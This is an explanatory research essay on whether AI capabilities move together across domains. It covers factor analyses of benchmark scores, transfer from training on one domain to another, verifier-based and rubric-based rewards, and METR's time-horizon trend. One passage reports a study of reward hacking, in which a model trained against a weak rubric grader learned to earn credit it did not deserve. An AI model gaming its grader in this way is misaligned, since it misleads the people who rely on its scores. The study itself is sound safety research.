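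Later studies with newer models also found that one dimension explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In parts of the table without gaps, the first component explained 78 to 90% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Two dimensions gave the best predictions, and adding more made them worse. Their final method, built on two dimensions, had a median error of 4.6 points.

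Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, which explains about half the variance. The benchmarks that make up most of it all have positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video comprehension, computer use and a factory-building game. A more varied set of tests probably has less in common, so the size of the general factor depends partly on what people have chosen to measure.

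### Correlations that come from the calendar

Most of these datasets mix models released years apart. Newer models are usually better at everything, so any two skills that improve over time will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

Suppose scores on two skills are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, and the average score on both rises by 10 points a year. Across four yearly groups of models, the rising averages contribute a variance of 125 to each skill, and the differences within years contribute 25. The skills share only the 125, so their correlation is 125/150, or 0.83, which is higher than the median correlation Epoch AI found between real benchmarks.

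Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The order is more likely to differ between benchmarks when the models were released within a few months of one another.

One way to remove the effect of release date is to fit a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyse only how far each model falls above or below it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. Models that scored above the line for one benchmark still tended to score above the lines for the others.

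Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar adjustment to a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings, and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using software tools. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. In an analysis with three factors, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before adjustment for release date and 59.6% after it, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data cannot establish that the share fell. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points.

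Model size presents a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and both these capabilities and measurement error influence the scores. It predicted scores on new kinds of benchmark better than a method that summarised the existing scores by principal components.

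However, adjusting for release date and size also removes real improvement, because later models have better data and training methods. A forecast of whether next year's models will be better at law as well as programming should therefore include the shared rise over time. The adjusted correlations are more relevant when choosing between two models released in the same month, or when predicting whether a breakthrough in programming will also raise scores in law. Even these correlations don't prove that one skill supports the other, because a developer with more money or better engineers may improve both separately.

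### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also analysed models from each period separately, which removes most of the effect of release date. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
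| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension, which separates models that search at length for an answer from models that mainly recall a lot. If so, a change in training method can loosen the link between domains, which would matter to forecasters.

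The evidence is thin. The last period has only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer's parallel analysis could not be applied to so few models, and it did not confirm a second component in any period where it could be applied. Saturation is another possible explanation. By late 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, and scores bunched near a ceiling correlate poorly even when the underlying abilities still move together.

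A smaller decline appears to have begun before reasoning models. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, which have seven models each. Krakauer attributes this to developers starting to specialise. Zhu's leaderboard has far more models, most of them from the reasoning era, and its first principal component still explains 79% of the variance, so if reasoning models weakened the general factor, they did not come close to eliminating it.

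### What a single number leaves out

In Epoch AI's component analysis, the second component is barely larger than chance would produce. It separates benchmarks of computer use and other multi-step tasks from benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards the multi-step end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This fits the common impression that Anthropic has concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks. Similarly, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models tend to score higher than the ECI predicts in software engineering and lower on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

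Claude's relative weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still have an advantage in software, but that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general ECI. The gap was larger for earlier Claude models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second dimension, and four of the five models at one end of it are again versions of Claude. But in their analysis, competition mathematics is at the same end as multi-step web search, with coding and the handling of long texts at the other, whereas Epoch AI's version has mathematics and multi-step tasks at opposite ends. The second dimension therefore seems to depend on which benchmarks an analyst includes, so it would be risky to treat it as a fixed trait of language models.

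*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that a single general factor fits a set of leaderboard scores if the statistical model also includes extra correlations between some benchmarks. For example, MMLU and GSM8K scores are more closely correlated than the general factor explains, because MMLU contains questions on science and mathematics.

Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, skill in one area comes at the expense of skill in another. After the first component was subtracted from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself would produce roughly this result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above zero on some benchmarks must be below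 zero on others. With five benchmarks of equal spread, the average correlation must be −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively correlated, at 0.59, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53.

Zhu tested whether extra dimensions improve prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. For the four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, the average accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear prediction methods, which performed best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. These four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The scores therefore have some structure beyond the general factor, but it adds little to what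 the average predicts.

These results all compare AI models with one another. A single dimension explains scores much less well when people are included. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both people and these models.

An extension of the ECI from late summer 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four. The formula subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the weighted sum and passes the result through an S-shaped curve, as before. The test-takers include nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that define them: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific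 knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) and older question-answering tests.

The leading models scored above every human level on the science axis, though this partly reflects how much those tests reward broad recall. On fluid intelligence they were probably above the average person but below experts, and on agentic capabilities they were about level with a skilled generalist. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the table was filled in, and the data alone did not determine the axes. Repeated runs gave different solutions until the researchers assumed, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. Four is therefore better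 read as a convenient number of axes than as a count of separate abilities.

### Evidence that works in one direction

Domains can be compared by how models solve tasks, as well as by how many they solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used tasks that the strongest earlier models had all solved. A language model read two correct solutions to the same task, including the reasoning and any tool use, and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgements into a predicted ability for a newer model, then compared the prediction with that model's results on harder tasks.

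Solutions to coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as solutions to mathematics and science problems did, with squared errors between 0.08 and 0.31. Mathematics and science solutions did not predict ability in coding and cybersecurity. The table gives the squared errors for predicting ability in those two domains. The last row is the error from assuming that each new model has the average ability of earlier models.

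| Solutions used | Error for coding | Error for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| None | 2.14 | 1.39 |

None of the predictions from mathematics or science was significantly better than using no solutions at all.

The experiment does not establish that ability in coding includes ability in mathematics but not the other way round. If two abilities correlate across a set of models, they correlate equally in both directions, so the asymmetry probably comes from the solutions and how well the judge can read them. In a coding or cybersecurity task, a model takes a series of actions in which it can plan well, waste effort or recover from mistakes. A correct answer to a mathematics question may reveal less. Coding and cybersecurity, the more informative domains, also both involve using tools, so the experiment could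 not separate the effect of the subject from that of the task format.

Forecasters can learn more from some domains than from others. A record of how a model carries out long tasks may help predict its mathematical ability, but its mathematics answers may be a poor guide to how it would handle long tasks. The method also depends on new models resembling old ones. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, and hiding the reasoning text from the judges removed only about half of the error.

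### One ability, or many skills paid for separately

In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, either of which would produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own data and effort to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

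Suppose a model's score on each skill equals a fixed weight times some quantity x, plus noise. In the deep world, x is the model's underlying ability. In the contingent world, x is what the developer spent on training, divided among the skills in fixed proportions. Both worlds follow the same equation, so they produce the same correlations and the same first principal component. More models or benchmarks of the same kind would not help tell them apart. The two worlds differ only in what happens when a developer changes the proportions or neglects a skill.

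The history of AI includes both narrow and broad gains in capability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic appears to have invested heavily in coding, and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. The mathematics gap later narrowed, which could be because Anthropic invested more in mathematics or because spillover from coding took time to appear. The gap is also small compared with the general trend. It is now within one ECI point, while 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since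 they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one ability covered them all. But developers might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

The link between scores and model size fits the deep world more easily, because developers do not usually enlarge a model to improve just one skill. But larger models also tend to learn from more text, which covers more skills, so this link does not settle the question either.

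Researchers without access to a developer's budget can still test models on unusual tasks that the models are unlikely to have trained for. If the deep reading is right, the results should follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a matrix of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep reading would predict. But scores on the image version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average, as one would expect if visual reasoning were a separate skill. With so few models, neither figure is precise. All three tests are also well known in psychology, and outsiders do not know what the models saw in training,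 so it is hard to know whether the tests were unusual for them.

AI scores in different domains may rise together without a single general ability behind them. Krakauer describes several theories from psychology that explain the positive correlations between human test scores in this way. One, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. Another is that abilities help one another to develop. If the first theory applied to AI, training in programming would help in mathematics to the extent that the two share component skills, such as keeping track of a long chain of steps, and would help much less in a domain with little overlap.

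The difference matters most when forecasting domains that attract little investment. In the deep world, a trend in programming helps forecast progress in household robotics even if nobody spends much on robots, whereas in the contingent world it helps only if developers also pay for progress in robotics. Epoch AI expects that capabilities would keep improving broadly in the contingent world too, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for each improvement. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers need to change the training in one domain, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect on the others.

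## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

*Transfer* is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. Researchers measure it by training a copy of a model on tasks from one domain and comparing it with the original on tasks from other domains. The two models differ only in that training, so any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from it. A correlation between finished models' scores in two domains cannot establish that training in one improved performance in the other.

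### How much data pretraining saves

An early measurement comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, who studied how well language models predict code in the programming language Python. They trained some models only on Python. They pretrained others on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, before training them on Python. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to predict Python equally well. When Python was scarce, D_T followed a simple formula:

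D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python the pretrained model was fine-tuned on, and N is roughly its number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the two powers are about 9.7 and 770, so D_T is about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case directly from their curves, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two in a single case.

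With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold, and the multiple falls from 475 to about 72. With ten times as many parameters, D_T grows 2.4-fold. Pretraining helps most when data from the target domain is scarce, and it helps larger models more. It also helps more when the pretraining data is more similar to the target domain. For the mix of text and other programming languages, the formula gives a D_T of about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as for text alone.

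Pretraining can also do harm. When Python was plentiful, small models that had started with English never caught up with models trained only on Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula:

prediction error = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of data from the target domain, and the other letters are constants. As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero but G remains, so G represents a gap that only data from the target domain can reduce. In a domain with a large G, scaling up pretraining alone would achieve little.

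Hernandez and colleagues studied transfer only to Python, and they did not test reinforcement learning or measure success on whole tasks. The newer experiments cover many more domains, but they report changes in scores and have not produced a comparable formula.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a *verifier*, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works in four steps:

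1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
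4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a task that the model solves 10% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of eight attempts.

A model may succeed more often because it has learned to check its work, which would help in almost any domain, or because it has learned the date format one tool requires, which would help only with that tool. Training reinforces both changes because the reward depends only on the result.

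Researchers commonly test for learning by holding back some tasks from the same collection. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cannot separate general skill from habits specific to that collection, because the held-back tasks use the same tools, templates and grader. An experiment in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the training questions of the MATH benchmark and another copy directly on the test questions. Both scored 74.0% on the test, up from 68.8% before training, and they scored almost the same as each other on three other benchmarks. The models learned equally well from either set of questions, so a good score on the held-back set does not show that what they learned would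 be useful elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of increasingly different ones. Accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the most similar set and by 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points on the next three, but fell by 2.5 points on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so that fall amounts to two problems. The steady decline across all five sets is stronger evidence that training helps less as problems become less similar.

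### From puzzles and mathematics to other subjects

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, in arithmetic from 29.6% to 45.2% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on either algebra or games lowered accuracy on abstract pattern puzzles from 6.5% to about 4%.

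Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The training included a bonus for correctly formatted answers, and a model that scores below 1% in geometry may be giving answers the grader can't parse. Transfer to outside benchmarks was less consistent. After training on the library's mathematics puzzles, the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, but a Llama model of similar size rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

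*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement, based on whether its final answers were correct. The other learned by imitating worked solutions written by a larger model.

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
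| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming by 11 points and did not worsen the other skills, while imitation worsened programming and both non-reasoning skills. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same difference between the two methods. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports this difference within mathematics as well. Models trained to find counterexamples improved on ordinary mathematics benchmarks with the reinforcement stage, not the imitation stage. Planning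 scores rose by more than 50 points under both methods, but these gains are harder to interpret because the scores started very low, and the original model may have been better at planning than its first score suggested.

Experiments differ on which domains transfer best. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on 1,000 questions from one of six domains. Training on questions about tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, compared with only 5 for mathematics, which was among the weakest sources overall. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics to be the best of four sources and the only one that helped every other domain. It measured a statistical guarantee on performance instead of the score, and it used different target domains. Nine of its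 twelve domain pairs showed improvement. Positive transfer between reasoning subjects therefore seems common, but forecasters cannot yet rely on a general ranking of sources.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website or editing files. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others. The table gives the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

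| Training environment | Before | After | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Training in BabyAI cut success in WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%. Agents transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Those trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Agents therefore struggled mostly with the change of environment, which Xi and colleagues link to differences in background knowledge and in what the agent sees and can do.

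Larger models have shown better transfer. Corecraft is a simulated computer-parts retailer in which an agent answers customer requests using 23 tools. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of its tasks. The model's success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on three outside benchmarks:

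- from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which tests customer service
- from 91.0% to 95.5% on calling several software functions at once
- from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 applications

The Toolathlon result is the most informative, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The gain there was about 60% of the gain on Corecraft itself. The model was about fifty times larger than the one Xi and colleagues used, but the outside tasks also had more in common with the training than in their study, because like Corecraft's tasks, they mostly required an agent to call software tools in the right order.

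Mehta and colleagues, whose employer Surge AI built Corecraft, suggest that its realism helped, but they did not train on a less realistic version for comparison. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that realism was not a main factor. How much information the agent had to handle and how much planning the tasks required mattered more. For example, training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, transferred better to a science environment than training on more realistic household tasks did.

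In the Surge AI study that criticised held-out tasks, Mehta and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran a formal test in 73% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added far fewer lines of code. But before the reinforcement stage the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so some of these habits may have come from imitation. The researchers also trained only one model, so they could not measure how much the result would vary from run to run.

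A still larger experiment covered only programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning alone to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including four that appeared after the researchers had collected the training tasks. On one of them, SWE-Marathon, agents build complete systems over several hours, and the training included no tasks that long. The model completed five of its 20 tasks, up from one.

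Most of the original model's failures on one benchmark were near misses, and the typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from training how to finish work. If they are right, such training should help most in domains where a model knows the subject but works carelessly, and less where it lacks the knowledge.

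Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), gains from GRPO on one coding benchmark mostly did not carry over to other coding benchmarks, while methods that learned mainly from failed attempts kept clear gains. So when an experiment finds no transfer, the cause may be the training method rather than a lack of shared skills between the domains.

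### Is verifiability a boundary?

All of this training needs a reward, which might limit it to tasks with checkable results. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The most suitable tasks have answers whose quality people agree on, and checks that are fast, have little noise, and can run in parallel. Better answers also get higher scores, even when none is perfect. Programming with good tests comes close, while writing a eulogy or giving career advice does not.

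The argument follows from how GRPO works, since it has no basis for preferring one attempt to another without a meaningful reward. But verifiability limits progress only if training on checkable tasks fails to improve performance on tasks that can't be checked, and developers can't construct good rewards for those tasks directly.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a verifier checking its answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, with a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences, scoring each whole response. Chat benchmark scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the evaluated model's answer to a reference model's.

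| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics with verifier | Chat with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved chat performance less than chat training did, achieving 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. But chat training improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics training did.

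The starting model had only been pretrained and was a very poor assistant, so mathematics training may just have taught it to answer the question. A model that already writes well might gain less. The judge was also a language model, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. But the gap remained when Yin and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

Like reward models, *rubrics* are a way to address the second condition. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6/9, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards*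 (2025) has a language model write the criteria from a reference answer and label each one as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, argues that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to check work that has no single right answer. Corecraft's rewards also came from rubrics, although most of their criteria were factual.

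A rubric makes the reward easier to compute, but a model can still learn to satisfy the grader without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They then had three leading models from different companies check the same criteria. Under the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

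A better grader solved only part of the problem. When language models judged the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the model learned to include more. Human experts might have judged differently, but the result still shows that rubric scores can rise while overall quality, as capable judges see it, falls.

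Researchers are working on remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) avoids graders by turning an open-ended task such as summarisation into a game. A program secretly makes one player the spy, and the players' rewards depend on the votes about who the spy is. The program can check those votes exactly, but being good at the game is only a proxy for writing a good summary.

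Verifiability is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. Developers can reward work that is hard to check, and stronger graders make those rewards more reliable. Progress on such work will probably depend on how good the graders are and how fully the grading criteria capture what people value.

### Training on everything

Developers can make or buy training tasks for every kind of work they want a model to do, so they do not have to rely on transfer. Yang and colleagues found that, on every target, training on a mix of all six of their domains beat training on any single domain. Xi and colleagues also report consistently strong results from mixed training in agent environments.

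How much variety a model needs in its training differs between fields. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents that work through a computer's command line did as well overall after training in four domains as in eight. Training in just two improved performance in some of the others. Robots needed more variety in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), which trained a program to correct the actions of an existing robot controller. Training on two tasks raised success on them from 18% to about 90%, but success on 18 other tasks fell from about 23% to between 1% and 20%, depending on the method. Widening the training to 16 and then 112 tasks made this drop smaller under every method.

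*Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, argues that a developer with enough money can now raise scores on almost any set of tasks that someone can describe. But there are enormously many such sets, and people find new uses for models as soon as the models improve, so there will always be tasks that nobody has trained for. Performance on those tasks depends on transfer.

Forecasts depend heavily on how strongly training transfers between domains. Suppose direct training raises performance by 10 points a year in each domain that receives it. If transfer is as strong as it was from Corecraft to Toolathlon, a domain without direct training gains about 6 points a year, or 30 in five years. If transfer is as weak as the average in Xi and colleagues' experiment, that domain gains less than 1 point a year, or about 4 in five years. A forecaster who looked only at the domains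 with direct training would see the same trend in both cases. These estimates are rough because the transfer ratios compare points on different benchmarks.

Weak transfer would not by itself make progress narrow. Pretraining still supplies knowledge about many domains at once, and the Surge AI experiments produced clear gains with only 363 to 1,700 tasks. If a few hundred well-made tasks are enough to improve a domain, developers can afford to cover many domains. But progress would then stay broad only as long as developers kept paying for new tasks across those domains. If they stopped in one field, its trend could flatten while programming continued to improve, even though the same methods would still work there. Forecasting progress in a neglected domain therefore requires estimating whether anyone will pay for training tasks and graders in it. These are cheap for puzzles that a program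 can generate and check, and more expensive for work that only experts can specify or that a robot has to carry out.

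## Do domains improve at the same rate?

Comparing rates of progress across domains requires a common unit, which neither benchmark percentages nor Epoch AI's domain indices provide. METR's time horizon uses human working time, which can be compared across domains, though an hour of mathematics and an hour of programming may not be equally hard for an AI system.

### From human working time to a trend

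Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
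3. The analyst fits a curve for each model that gives its chance of success on tasks of different lengths.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The analyst plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line.

Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The researchers collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and made their own estimates of how long 21 of the tasks take.

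The curve in the third step is:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. With logarithms to base 2, β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate.

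For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in just over six years.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached the same conclusion by treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling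 time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure how long a task takes a person new to the project, not how long a model can work unattended. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

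### Software horizons in 2026

| Model | Date METR published its horizon | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Above 16 hours, no precise value |

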